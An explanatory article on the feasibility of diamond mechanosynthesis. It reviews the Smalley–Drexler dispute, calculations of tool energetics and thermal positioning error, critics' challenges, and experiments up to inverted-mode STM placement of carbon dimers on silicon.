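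Bonding the germanium tool's dimer to the diamond released 3.69 eV, so pulling the tool away with its dimer would take the same 3.69 eV. Leaving the dimer on the diamond would take 4.35 eV, because that end state was 0.66 eV higher in energy than the starting point. For the silicon tool the difference was much larger. The arm can supply the extra energy, so an uphill reaction is not impossible, but with both tools it would take less energy to pull the dimer away than to leave it on the diamond.

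The team then ran five short simulations of each tool's withdrawal, this time including the motion of the atoms. The germanium tool left its dimer behind in one of the five, and the silicon tool in none. In the patent's words, the tools were "more efficient at removing dimers than depositing them". These results, from Smalley's opponents, are a clear example of the sticky-fingers problem he described.

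Two years later, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same kind of tool and the same face of diamond.

| | Silicon tool | Germanium tool |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released on bonding to diamond | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Cost of pulling away with the dimer | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Cost of pulling away and leaving the dimer | 5.38 eV | 4.35 eV |
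| Runs that left the dimer, 2004 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Verdict in 2006 | works at 80 K, not controllable at 300 K | works up to 300 K |

In the 2006 simulations, the tool also placed a second dimer one space away from the first, then fitted a third between them. A version of the tool containing tin released its dimer reliably but was left deformed.

Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* lists Freitas, Merkle and Peng among the 2006 team, so the later result did not come from critics of the earlier one. It reports that the work took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, about twice the 2004 figure. Both studies used the same software and the same general approximation for how electrons behave. The later study simulated the tool's withdrawal in steps, but that alone does not explain why a tool that mostly failed at room temperature in the earlier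 study worked at that temperature in the later one.

The 2004 result was not very firm. The patent estimates from the five germanium runs that the tool would succeed about 20 per cent of the time, but one success in five is compatible with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. Each run also covered only a trillionth of a second. To withdraw by even a tenth of a nanometre in that time, the tool has to move at 100 metres per second, a thousand times faster than the tip of Drexler's arm. A slow pull gives the atoms far longer to take the easier path. The 2006 result is more encouraging and rests on more computing, but relying on it would be unwise when such similar methods had recently given the opposite answer.

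Other designers tried to prevent sticking through the design of the tool itself. *Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* (2005) describes a stiff hydrocarbon tool that holds a carbon dimer by strained bonds. Transferring the dimer to diamond, graphene (a single sheet of carbon atoms) or a carbon nanotube relieves the strain, so the reaction should release energy overall.

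Loaded tools can also stick to the wrong thing, including one another. The 2004 team found that one germanium tool could strip hydrogen from another over a barrier of only 0.48 eV. At room temperature, heat would overcome that barrier in roughly ten microseconds of close contact. Tools loose in a flask would soon ruin one another, which is a good reason to fix them in place and keep them apart, as a nanofactory would.

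### Does precise chemistry need water?

Enzymes can work in liquids other than water, contrary to what Smalley wrote. In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov reported that a fat-splitting enzyme from pig pancreas worked in a liquid that was 99 per cent organic solvent. With still less water, it survived for many hours at 100°C and remained active. Chemists now routinely use enzymes in organic solvents, partly because some reactions run in the useful direction only when water is scarce. But enzymes usually work much more slowly in these solvents, and most need a little water bound to their surface.

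The counterexample refutes Smalley's claim as he stated it, but it does not help Drexler much. An enzyme in solvent still makes the kinds of molecules that enzymes make, and no enzyme makes diamond. Smalley was right that a builder who depends on natural enzymes cannot produce silicon crystals or steel. His explanation, that enzymes cannot build anything "chemically unstable in water", is odd because his examples include copper, which is used for water pipes. Water is a more serious problem during construction, because a half-built crystal of silicon or diamond has dangling bonds that would react with it before the next piece arrived.

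The other side of Smalley's dilemma was that precise chemistry without water is unexplored. He overstated this, because industry already grows diamond without any liquid. In one common method, which the Zyvex Labs patent describes, a mixture of methane and hydrogen passes over a wire heated to between 1,750 and 2,800°C. The heat breaks the molecules into radicals, which land on a cooler surface nearby and bond to the crystal. Where and when they bond is random, so this is not mechanosynthesis, but it shows that diamond can be built without enzymes.

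Water helps an enzyme mainly by making its protein chain fold into the right shape and by surrounding electrical charges that would otherwise disturb the reaction. A small cage of carbon atoms doesn't need water to hold its shape, because strong bonds keep it rigid. To deal with the charges, Drexler proposed attaching chemical groups beside the reactive spot to imitate the effect of a solvent. He added that a machine can hold two molecules in the best position while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, which gives even an unlikely reaction many chances to occur. These suggestions are reasonable, but a designer would still have to find out whether they work for each reaction.

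### How short is the list?

A few reactions can still make many different things. The ribosome makes nearly all the proteins in nature by joining twenty standard amino acids with one kind of bond. An assembler that builds diamond might likewise need only a few reactions, if each worked reliably and in many different places.

Freitas and Merkle set out such a list in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008). It has nine kinds of tool, which use only carbon, hydrogen and germanium. The three main ones remove a hydrogen atom, add a hydrogen atom and place a carbon dimer. In outline, a builder would strip the hydrogen from a chosen patch of diamond, place carbon on the exposed atoms, and cap any remaining dangling bonds with hydrogen. The other six tools mostly serve as handles, carry single carbon or germanium atoms, or help prepare the main three.

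The paper describes 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps in all. It reports calculated energies for 1,620 arrangements of tool and workpiece, and identifies 354 unwanted side reactions, slightly more than one per step. In theory, the nine tools could build all nine tools and reload them after use, starting from a diamond surface or a small seed molecule and a supply of four simple gases. They could also make diamond of any size with its main types of surface, as well as graphene, nanotubes and several kinds of carbon chain.

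This is a good answer to Smalley for one family of materials. He had seen no convincing argument that the list could be long enough to be useful, and the 2008 set provides several dozen specific sequences that anyone can check. But it falls well short of what Drexler had promised in his second letter, which included metals and semiconductors in "chemically diverse structures". The set has no oxygen, nitrogen or silicon, and the diamond it makes is unstrained, whereas the curved parts of a very small bearing must be strained. Freitas, Allis and Merkle (2006), in *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, acknowledged that no single tool tip could be expected to make arbitrary structures. Each new material requires more tools and another search for side reactions.

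Freitas and Merkle expected the reactions to be highly reliable at 80 K but only moderately so at room temperature. To achieve an error rate of one in 10^15, a factory would therefore have to operate at low temperature or use more reliable reactions.

### What the calculations cannot settle

All of these energies come from density functional theory, a standard method that estimates a molecule's energy from how densely its electrons are spread through space. Merkle and Freitas put the typical error of a slightly cruder version at 0.14 eV. Reaction rates depend exponentially on energy, so an error of that size in a barrier, though small beside a bond of several electronvolts, changes the rate about 200-fold at room temperature and several hundred million-fold at 80 K. Cooling makes a tool more dependable only if the calculation ranks the two bonds correctly, because with the wrong ranking it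 makes the tool fail more consistently.

Merkle and Freitas did not think such errors mattered much, because positional control prevents most of the alternative reactions from starting. That is reasonable for reactions in the wrong place, but it does not cover release, where both outcomes begin from the same position, or the branching reaction paths that worried Smalley.

A calculation also covers only the arrangements that someone thought to include, so the 354 side reactions are just the ones Freitas and Merkle found. In 2003 they acknowledged how hard it is to guarantee that a molecule has no unexpected stable shape, and they had looked closely at only one of their tools, the silicon version. The tools also still have to be built. The Zyvex Labs patent proposes laying tool molecules tip-down on a surface, growing a diamond crystal around each one as a handle, and then breaking the handle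 off with the tool on its end. Someone has to get the chemistry of each step working.

The sensible test is to pull a real tool back from a surface and see where the dimer ends up. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) did this on silicon at 4 K, using a germanium tool, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The dimer stayed on the silicon as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, even though they had calculated that its bond to the tool was very slightly stronger than its new bond to the surface.

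## Can a nanoscale arm hold a molecule still enough?

The tool that left its dimers on silicon worked at 4 K, where atoms barely move, but Drexler's arms would work at room temperature, where heat constantly shakes them. By calculation, an arm about as stiff as diamond could still hold a molecule steady to within a small fraction of an atom's width, and the physicists who criticised the proposal after Smalley mostly accepted this. They objected instead to problems such as surfaces that rearrange themselves and parts that stick together or heat up. These are better objections than Smalley's, and some still have no full answer.

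### How far heat moves the arm

An arm behaves like a spring: push its tip sideways and it pushes back. Its stiffness, s, is the force that moves the tip by a given distance, in newtons per metre (N/m). Moving the tip a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of ½sx². Heat supplies each such motion with ½kT on average, so the average of x² is kT/s. The square root of this is the root-mean-square displacement, a typical distance between the tip and the place where it should be:

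σ = √(kT/s)

At 300 K, kT is 4.1 × 10^−21 joules. Dividing this by an arm's stiffness of 10 N/m and taking the square root gives the arm's root-mean-square thermal displacement, 2 × 10^−11 metres, or 0.02 nm. A soft, protein-like arm with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m would move by 0.2 nm, more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Cooling the stiff arm to 4 K reduces its displacement to about 0.002 nm.

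The positions follow a bell curve, so errors many times larger than σ are extremely rare. *Single molecule measurements and biological motors* shows this bell curve for an object held in a trap that acts like a weak spring. The measured positions match the curve predicted from the temperature and the trap's stiffness.

Suppose the next site where the molecule could bond is 0.25 nm from the intended one. Under a strict rule, the placement is a miss whenever the tip is more than 0.125 nm off target, which is half the distance to that site.

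| Stiffness | Temperature | Typical displacement | Chance of a miss towards one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 300 K | 0.2 nm | about 1 in 4 |
| 10 N/m | 300 K | 0.02 nm | about 1 in 2.5 billion |
| 17 N/m | 300 K | 0.016 nm | about 1 in 10^15 |
| 10 N/m | 4 K | 0.002 nm | effectively zero |

Raising the stiffness from 10 to 17 N/m cuts misses by a factor of several hundred thousand, enough to reach the error rate Drexler gave for a mature factory. This is the main reason he insists on stiff materials. Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* gives another reason, that stiff structures are easier to model because small errors in the calculated forces hardly change their behaviour.

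Stiffness also explains the arm's size. A rod's bending stiffness grows as the fourth power of its width and falls as the cube of its length, so shrinking every dimension tenfold makes the rod a tenth as stiff. A solid diamond rod with the dimensions of Drexler's arm, 100 nm long and 30 nm wide, would have a stiffness of about 125 N/m. Drexler's arm would be softer because it has joints and a hollow core. Proteins are hundreds of times softer than diamond, so a protein rod of the same size would have a stiffness of at most a few tenths of a newton per metre.

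A stiff arm does not help much if another part of the system is floppy. Freitas and Merkle require stiffness in every part of the loop that runs from the tool's tip, through the arm and its base, to the workpiece. Drexler estimated that the simplest tool for removing hydrogen, which is long and thin, has a sideways stiffness of only about 6 N/m. On a perfectly rigid arm, it would still miss about once in a million attempts. On a 10 N/m arm, the tool and arm together have a stiffness of 3.75 N/m, and the tool would miss about once in 12,000 attempts. Drexler suggested a braced version with a stiffness of 65 N/m, which would miss about once in 190 million attempts on the same arm.

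### Other ways to make a mistake

A tool in exactly the right place can still fail if the reaction takes too long. At a million operations a second, the tool might touch the workpiece for a tenth of a microsecond. Heat takes twenty-odd microseconds on average to carry a reaction over a barrier of 0.5 eV, so more than 99 per cent of attempts would fail. Keeping failures below one in 10^15 would require a barrier below roughly 0.27 eV.

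The machine can push with a billionth of a newton over 0.05 nm, which supplies about 0.3 eV and would make many reactions feasible. But the same push can help an unwanted reaction over its energy barrier, and it would bend an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m by 0.1 nm. The designer can correct for the bending if the force is the same every time.

The angle matters too, because a dimer that arrives tilted may attach by one atom when the design calls for two. Reactions differ in how much tilt or displacement they can tolerate, so the limits must be worked out for each one. *Modeling the recharging of used hydrogen abstraction tool* did this for the step that removes the captured hydrogen from a used tool, calculating which tool positions would work and the best path between them.

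The spring formula also leaves out the surface's pull on the tool. A dangling bond beside the target attracts the tool, and at close range this pull may increase faster than the arm's resistance as the tool moves toward the bond. If it does, the tool snaps across to the wrong atom. In the silicon experiment, 13 of 197 attempts failed at a temperature where thermal misses should be practically impossible, so something other than the thermal motion given in the table caused those failures.

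### Will the parts keep their shape?

Richard Jones, a physicist who prefers to work with proteins and DNA, accepted Drexler's method for calculating thermal motion. In 2005 he listed what he thought was still missing in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. In the comments, he described the list as the report he would write on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal but offer $2 million for preliminary studies.

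His first challenge was about surface reconstruction, in which the atoms at the surface of a crystal shift to use up their dangling bonds. This happens often. On the silicon face in the experiments above, for example, neighbouring surface atoms lean together and bond in pairs. A tiny gear is nearly all surface, and Drexler's designs often strain the bonds as well. Jones pointed out that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon, which would be a problem for a gear tooth.

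A part doesn't have to be in its most stable form to be useful, as Jones acknowledged. Diamond, for example, would turn into graphite if its atoms could get over the energy barrier. Suppose a part has a million places where a rearrangement could start, and we want a 90 per cent chance that it will last ten years. Each place then needs a barrier of about 1.7 eV at room temperature, or 2.3 eV at 400 K. Strong carbon bonds could provide a barrier that high, but a badly strained part might not.

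Drexler's side has a good reply for finished surfaces, which can be capped with hydrogen so that no dangling bonds remain. Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist and otherwise a strong critic, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Drexler had made a "careful and clever choice" of material. But the hydrogen has to be removed during building. Freitas and Merkle's 2008 tool set answers part of this challenge with calculations for each step on unstrained diamond, but it doesn't establish whether a strained gear would survive.

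Moriarty also pointed out that any surface in equilibrium above absolute zero contains some defects, because there are many more ways to arrange an imperfect surface than a perfect one. In diamond, these defects would be too rare to be a serious obstacle. A defect that takes 1 eV to form would appear at about one site in 10^17 at room temperature, and most defects in diamond take much more energy. The objection is stronger for weakly bonded materials.

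### A machine full of wobbling parts

Second, Jones challenged Drexler for applying the thermal calculation to only one design, the arm. Holding a tip steady to less than an atom's width is necessary, but a factory also needs gears that mesh and belts that line up. In the computer simulations Jones had seen, the software fixed parts of the machine rigidly in space, but a real machine's mountings would shake too.

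If ten parts, each with a stiffness of 10 N/m, are stacked, the stack has a stiffness of 1 N/m and its tip's position varies by 0.064 nm. The tip would then miss towards a neighbouring site about once in 40 attempts. The designer would have to make the lower parts much stiffer than the tip, or hold them at several points.

Freitas and Merkle had considered the mountings in their design for a floating assembler. They required its shell to be stiff enough to hold the positioning device steady against thermal noise, and calculated that three atmospheres of pressure would stretch the wall by only 0.002 nm. They also pointed out that living cells contain working molecular machines, so thermal noise cannot make such machines impossible in general. This answers the broadest objections but not Jones's, because biological machines are flexible and use thermal motion to do their work. He asked for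 simulations of a fairly complex machine with both the mechanism and its mounting free to shake, which is a reasonable request before anyone builds one.

### Sticking and sliding

Van der Waals forces pull two flat faces together with a pressure of about A/(6πd³), where d is the distance between the faces and A, the Hamaker constant, measures how strongly the materials attract. For diamond, A is about 3 × 10^−19 joules. At a gap of 0.3 nm, roughly the distance at which unbonded atoms touch, the pressure is about 6,000 atmospheres.

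The van der Waals attraction between two touching flat faces, each 10 nm square, is 60 billionths of a newton, over a trillion times the weight of a diamond cube with faces that size. Pulling the cube straight off another flat face would take about 55 eV of energy, as much as breaking fifteen carbon–carbon bonds, and an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m would bend by 6 nm before the cube came loose. At a gap of 1 nm the force is 37 times weaker. Designers therefore have to keep flat faces apart or make the contacts small. They can also use the attraction, which *Nanosystems* treats as one way to fasten parts together.

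Attraction alone does not stop two surfaces from sliding, because the area in contact can stay the same as they move. Resistance to sliding depends largely on how the atoms line up. Two egg cartons stacked the same way lock together, but if you turn one of them, the bumps no longer fit the hollows and it slides easily. Crystal surfaces can also slide easily when their atoms don't line up, which physicists call structural superlubricity.

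In 2004 Martin Dienwiebel and colleagues measured the friction between a graphite crystal and a flake of graphite dragged over it, with roughly a hundred atoms in contact. The friction was about 0.2 billionths of a newton when the two lattices lined up and about 0.015 billionths, close to the smallest force the instrument could detect, when they did not. In 2018 Yiming Song and colleagues found very low friction between graphite and boron nitride over contacts micrometres wide, in ordinary air. The atoms in the two crystals are spaced slightly differently, so the surfaces cannot lock together completely even when they line up.

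A supporter commenting on Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* listed superlubricity among the advantages of molecular manufacturing. Jones agreed that clean diamond surfaces should have low friction, especially if their lattices do not match, but he worried about the enormous sliding area inside a factory. He also noted that Drexler's estimates of sliding friction were much too low where they could be compared with simulations from 1992.

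Even at the friction measured for graphite, Drexler's arms would produce a lot of heat. Doing the chemistry for a kilogram of product an hour would take half a gram of arms, or about six thousand trillion of them. If each arm had one sliding contact moving at 10 cm per second, the lower of Dienwiebel's two friction figures would give about 9 kilowatts of heat in total, as much as three or four electric kettles. The higher figure would give about 125 kilowatts, far too much for a comfortable desktop machine. Microscope measurements also usually involve sliding at micrometres per second or less, so applying them to Drexler's arms means extrapolating to speeds at least a hundred thousand times higher.

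Jones doubted that "friction" was the right concept at this scale. When a machine stretches its bonds so far that they stop behaving like ideal springs, energy passes from the intended motion into random vibration, which is heat. The machine then shakes more, and its parts become more likely to rearrange.

One supporter replied that the machines could run cooler and more slowly. If friction is proportional to speed, running at a tenth of the speed cuts the heat each arm produces a hundredfold. Ten times as many arms could then match the original output with a tenth of the total heat. This works for drag, but not for friction that stays the same at low speed, as it does when surfaces catch and slip.

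In Scientific American in 2001, the Harvard chemist George Whitesides repeated Smalley's doubts about fingers and also raised the problem of heat. He argued that pulling atoms from their places would take a lot of energy and that putting them down would release a lot, so an assembler would need both a good power supply and good cooling. If each carbon atom released 3 eV as heat, making a kilogram of diamond an hour would produce about 7 kilowatts. That much heat would be inconvenient, but it wouldn't rule out the machine. Drexler's list of claims, which GiveWell reproduces, includes cooling a cubic centimetre that gives off 100 kilowatts.

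Whitesides's opinion had some influence. GiveWell reports that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Its report cited only Whitesides, the letters between Drexler and Smalley, and one paper by Phoenix and Drexler. The relevant pages also seemed to be mostly about the older idea of floating assemblers, so they are weak evidence against the factory.

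### Motors and stray molecules

The factory needs a motor, and Drexler designed an electrostatic one. It resembles a Van de Graaff generator running backwards, driven by electric charges on a moving part. The part becomes charged when electrons pass between materials that hold them with different strengths. The electrons have to tunnel across a small gap because bare metal surfaces would stick if they touched.

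Jones objected that *Nanosystems* gave only an outline of the motor, without naming the materials, and that metal surfaces are particularly likely to rearrange. Tunnelling also requires precise spacing, because a thermal movement of 0.02 nm changes the current by about 60 per cent. A motor with many contacts could average out such changes, but a movement of 0.2 nm would change the current a hundredfold. Supporters suggested starting with something simpler, such as a lever that electric forces flip between two positions, or supplying power with a laser. These are sensible ways to begin, but neither is a tested design for Drexler's motor.

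The inside must also stay clean, because a single oxygen or water molecule could ruin a reactive tool, but raw materials have to get in and products have to get out. Drexler's sorting wheels would bring in the raw materials. Jones replied that biology's selective pumps, the best evidence that such sorting is possible, depend on being flexible and often let the wrong thing through. He wanted a detailed design that used rigid materials and kept out all oxygen and water.

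That last demand is too strong. Jones observed in the comments that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation. But the factory doesn't need perfection, and the minimum energy for moving an unwanted molecule out against a concentration ratio of 10^15 is only about 0.9 eV at room temperature. If one in every 10^15 molecules entering the factory were unwanted, about 25 billion of them would come in with the acetylene for a kilogram of diamond. If each ruined one arm, the factory would lose one arm in 250,000 per kilogram, which spare arms could cover for a long time. Experiments still have to determine whether rigid wheels can sort that well and whether the seals around them would leak.

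Jones's final challenge was about how to get from present technology to the first machine. He saw scientific interest in Freitas's direct approach with microscope tips, but no way to get from soft machines to hard ones. When supporters pointed to a technology roadmap the Foresight Institute was preparing, he called it a step in the right direction and said he had joined its working group for that reason. He still thought, correctly, that a timeline of 15 years was "simply not credible".

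### Moriarty and Phoenix

Moriarty and Chris Phoenix had the most detailed argument about the first steps in an exchange of letters. Phoenix was then at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing. The exchange began with an eight-page letter from Moriarty, which Jones introduced in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, and had grown to 56 pages by January 2005.

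Moriarty first objected to Freitas's plan to grow a diamond handle around each tool molecule. The handle had to be an upside-down pyramid, and he saw no good reason to expect the crystal to grow into that shape. Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, in which a broken microscope tip bonds to the tool and lifts it off the surface. Moriarty then quoted Freitas, who had himself called the result an "inferior tool" because the experimenter has poor control over the tool's position and angle, and even over how many molecules come up. This was a fair criticism, since an unknown angle at the handle undoes the precision that the stiff arm is supposed to provide.

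He also asked how the operator would find the same spot again after changing tools. In a minimal cycle, the operator would remove a hydrogen atom, switch tools, return to the bare site and add carbon. Hal Finney, who defended Drexler in these discussions, wrote in a comment on Soft Machines that Moriarty did not expect anyone to repeat such a cycle several times within five years.

They also disagreed more broadly about how much the choice of material matters. Moriarty thought a suitable surface needs almost no dangling bonds, strong resistance to atoms moving across it, and directional covalent bonds. Hydrogen-capped diamond and silicon meet these conditions, but most of the periodic table does not. Phoenix preferred a broad definition of mechanosynthesis, so that if one chemistry failed, engineers could try another. Jones complained that every material they had to discard took them further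 from a machine that could make anything. His objection is a good argument against the "universal assembler" of 1986, but a much weaker one against a factory that makes only diamond.

Phoenix also argued that a designer can ignore chemical details above a few nanometres and treat a block as having a certain mass and stiffness, much as a circuit designer uses transistors without thinking about quantum mechanics. Moriarty answered that the underlying chemistry determines which faces the blocks have, and therefore how they stick or join. Phoenix's approach seems fine for the inside of a large, capped block, but Moriarty was right that someone must first work out the chemistry of the surfaces where blocks meet.

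The exchange left Moriarty more sceptical of molecular manufacturing than before. He told readers of Soft Machines that one successful cycle on a carefully chosen material would not "open the flood gates". But he and Freitas agreed to keep discussing the experiments in private. Moriarty said he would try a reaction in his own laboratory if someone found a plausible way to do it, and he later tried one.

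## Has anything been built by moving atoms and molecules into place?

Yes, but experimenters have built only very small patterns and molecules this way. They have spelled words with single atoms, pulled chosen atoms out of silicon and, in 2026, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots and joined some of the pairs into chains of four atoms. Nobody has made anything that resembles a machine part. The 2026 experiments still bear directly on Smalley's argument, because the experimenters knew which atoms were on the end of their tool and made the new bonds by pushing and pulling alone.

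### From xenon atoms to silicon atoms

In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of an STM to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface, a few degrees above absolute zero, to spell the company's initials. Xenon hardly forms chemical bonds, so only a weak attraction held the atoms to the nickel. This let the tip pull them along, but a little warmth would have scattered them. The experiment proved that an STM could position individual atoms, but it involved almost no chemistry.

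Researchers first broke strong bonds with electricity. In the 1990s they learned to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-capped silicon with the current from an STM tip. Some of the electrons transfer energy to the silicon-hydrogen bond, which vibrates until the hydrogen comes off. Laboratories still use this method to make devices from single dopant atoms. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used an STM tip for every step of joining two small molecules on copper. They cut an iodine atom off each molecule with current, pushed the remaining fragments together with the tip, and joined them with more current.

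Later experiments moved atoms by force alone. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues gently pressed the tip of an AFM onto a chosen silicon atom, with no voltage, and lifted the atom out of the surface. They also put a single atom back into a gap. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped atoms between the tip and the surface at room temperature, and wrote "Si" in silicon atoms in a layer of tin.

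These experiments did break and make strong bonds by mechanical force. Their weakness was that the operator could not choose the last few atoms of the tip. A tip can also rearrange a surface that the operator only meant to look at. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe a film of gold particles, each about 2 nm across, that a tapping AFM tip scanned 62 times in eight hours. The tip steadily moved particles from one cluster to another, and the pattern in the scanned area became visibly coarser than the pattern next to it.

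### The Nottingham attempt on diamond

According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*, a British research council gave Moriarty £1.53 million over five years in 2008 to investigate building diamond with a microscope tip. The experiments, meant to test Freitas and Merkle's proposals, were due to start that October.

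They dropped diamond after about ten months because they could barely get an image of its surface. Moriarty later explained that good diamond surfaces take a lot of work to prepare. Silicon is much easier, because heating it to about 1,200°C with an electric current and letting it cool routinely produces large, atomically flat terraces. The group turned to silicon and moved pairs of its surface atoms by mechanical force. The Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)* describes this work. The failure on diamond is a good reason to start with silicon, but it is weak evidence against Freitas and Merkle's reactions, because the imaging problems arose before the group could test them.

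The tip's unknown structure was still a problem. In 2023 Bothra and colleagues reported transferring single gold atoms with a carbon radical attached to a surface, and Cowie and colleagues count this among the first demonstrations of single mechanosynthetic steps. Chemists had designed the reactive molecule, so it was much closer than a blunt piece of silicon to the tools Drexler had in mind.

### Turning the microscope upside down

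CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has taken this idea furthest. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on Somewhereville, the website of one of the company's scientists, it began as Nanofactory Corporation, which Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. The Canadian government has paid for part of the work. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the company's main papers, so these experiments continue the programme whose calculations looked uncertain in 2004.

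An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope (STM) holds a sharp tip of uncertain structure over a flat, well-understood surface. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their moving probe ends in a flat piece of silicon crystal, and identical molecules standing on the sample below act as sharp tips that each image the probe.

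Inverted-mode STM deliberately uses an effect that others had seen before. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe picking up a single C60 molecule, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms, on the end of an AFM tip. The atoms of the silicon surface then appeared as five-lobed shapes, because each surface atom was sharper than the ball and traced the five-sided face pointing down at it.

The probe starts as a silicon pyramid 0.2 mm tall on a chip 3 mm square. The team heats it to 1,200°C for five minutes, which cleans it and blunts the top into a useful flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. One measured 66 by 30 nm. They can heat the same chip at least a dozen times and get a fresh, clean terrace each time. In earlier attempts, they pushed a silicon tip into the sample and drew it out under high voltage, and getting a usable crystal face that way took from a few hours to a month.

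Each molecule is a tool with a small, rigid cage of carbon atoms as its body and one germanium atom at the cage's top corner. Three short legs extend down from the cage and bond to the silicon sample through oxygen atoms at their ends. A pair of carbon atoms stands up from the germanium, capped by an iodine atom. The team evaporates the molecules onto the sample sparsely enough that the images they produce of the probe mostly don't overlap.

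Not every molecule lands upright, but a flat probe distinguishes those that do from those that don't. A fallen molecule is too short to reach the terrace before a standing one does, so it produces a faint image or none. The probe also has to be nearly parallel to the sample. Across 20 nm, a one-degree tilt raises one side of the terrace by about 0.35 nm, which is as tall as the molecules appear. With one probe, a tilt of about one degree hid the top terrace completely.

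The arrangement also solves a problem Moriarty raised with Phoenix, which was how an operator would find the same spot again after changing tools. In inverted mode, the build site is on the probe and travels with it. To change tools, the operator moves the probe over another molecule, which immediately produces an image of the same site.

### One reaction, step by step

1. **Choosing the site.** The operator scans the probe with a capped molecule and picks a spot a few nanometres across. A natural flaw nearby, such as a stray dangling bond, serves as a landmark.

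2. **Preparing the site.** To place carbon, the operator first removes two hydrogen atoms from the silicon with pulses of voltage, leaving two dangling bonds. To remove hydrogen mechanically, this step is unnecessary.

3. **Uncapping the tool.** The operator raises the voltage to around 4 volts until the iodine comes off and exposes a carbon radical. The height reading jumps by 0.2 or 0.3 nm and the image becomes less sharp. In the carbon experiments this happens away from the site, so that the loose iodine does not land on it.

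4. **Lining up.** The uncapped tool can make out the rows of atoms on the probe but not the individual atoms in them. The operator therefore lays a grid over the earlier, sharper image and uses it to work out where the target is, correcting for the slow drift of the microscope.

5. **Approaching.** The operator sets the voltage to zero, so that no current flows, and switches off the feedback circuit. The probe and the tool then move together by a set distance.

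6. **Pulling back and looking.** The operator separates them and scans again. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 0.05 nm deeper, and so on until something does.

7. **Checking with a fresh tool.** The operator moves the probe over a capped molecule that has taken no part in the reaction, and takes a new image.

Only the tool's approach and withdrawal are mechanosynthesis in the strict sense. Voltage prepares the tool and, usually, the site. This division seems fair, since Smalley's objections were about the moment when a tool makes a bond and lets go. A factory would still need a way to prepare tools and sites.

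### Removing hydrogen

Barrera and colleagues first tried removing one hydrogen atom from the hydrogen-capped probe. They calculated how the atom's energy changes with the tool's distance. When the tool is 0.1 nm too far away, the hydrogen faces a barrier of about 1.2 eV. In ordinary chemistry, heat carries atoms over such barriers, but the experiment ran at 4.4 K, where the typical thermal energy is only 0.0004 eV. Moving the tool closer shrinks the barrier until it disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 eV lower. In practice the hydrogen moves slightly before the barrier disappears, because it is light enough to tunnel through what remains.

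The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. The team think the tool broke between approaches in the other trial. They then pushed too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area of the probe.

The figure of 27 counts every trial in which the reaction worked, including seven in which the tool removed a different hydrogen atom from the one the team had targeted. It therefore removed the right atom in 20 of 28 trials. When the team went on to remove a second hydrogen atom, to make a pair of dangling bonds, the tool removed exactly one atom in all 24 trials and produced the intended pair in 21. The errors may well come from alignment, which relies on a grid drawn over an image that no longer shows single atoms. Heat is an unlikely cause at this temperature.

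Some of these mistakes are easy to repair. A dangling bond can hop to the other atom of its silicon pair, and the operator can make it hop back by scanning over it. The team don't know why some molecules, which they describe as "broken", suddenly stop giving a usable image. They also don't know why only some of the molecules that image bare silicon well still do so once hydrogen covers the probe.

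### Placing carbon

Adding atoms is harder than removing them because the tool has to release the atom it carries. The pairs of atoms on the silicon surface lie side by side in long rows separated by troughs. Cowie and colleagues prepared two dangling bonds facing each other across a trough and brought an uncapped tool to a point midway between them.

According to their simulations, the upper carbon atom first bonds to one of the two silicon atoms. As the tool withdraws, the bond between germanium and carbon stretches and breaks, which leaves the carbon dimer standing upright on the silicon. The spent tool still attracts the dimer slightly and steadies it. When the tool is far enough away, the dimer tips across the trough and bonds to the other silicon atom, forming a bridge between the two.

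The team repeated the operation beside the first dimer, then brought fresh tools, each used up by a single transfer, to the dimers on the surface. A carbon dimer from the tool bonded to one on the surface, and the resulting chain came partly away from the silicon. The tool then detached, and the longer chain settled back across the trough.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon dimer | 184 of 197 | 93% |
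| Place another beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one dimer to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen its neighbour to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

All four steps in a row would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The result is two chains side by side, with eight carbon atoms in total. The largest pattern is an X of nine dimers, or 18 carbon atoms. The dimers stayed in place during days to weeks of further imaging at 4 K.

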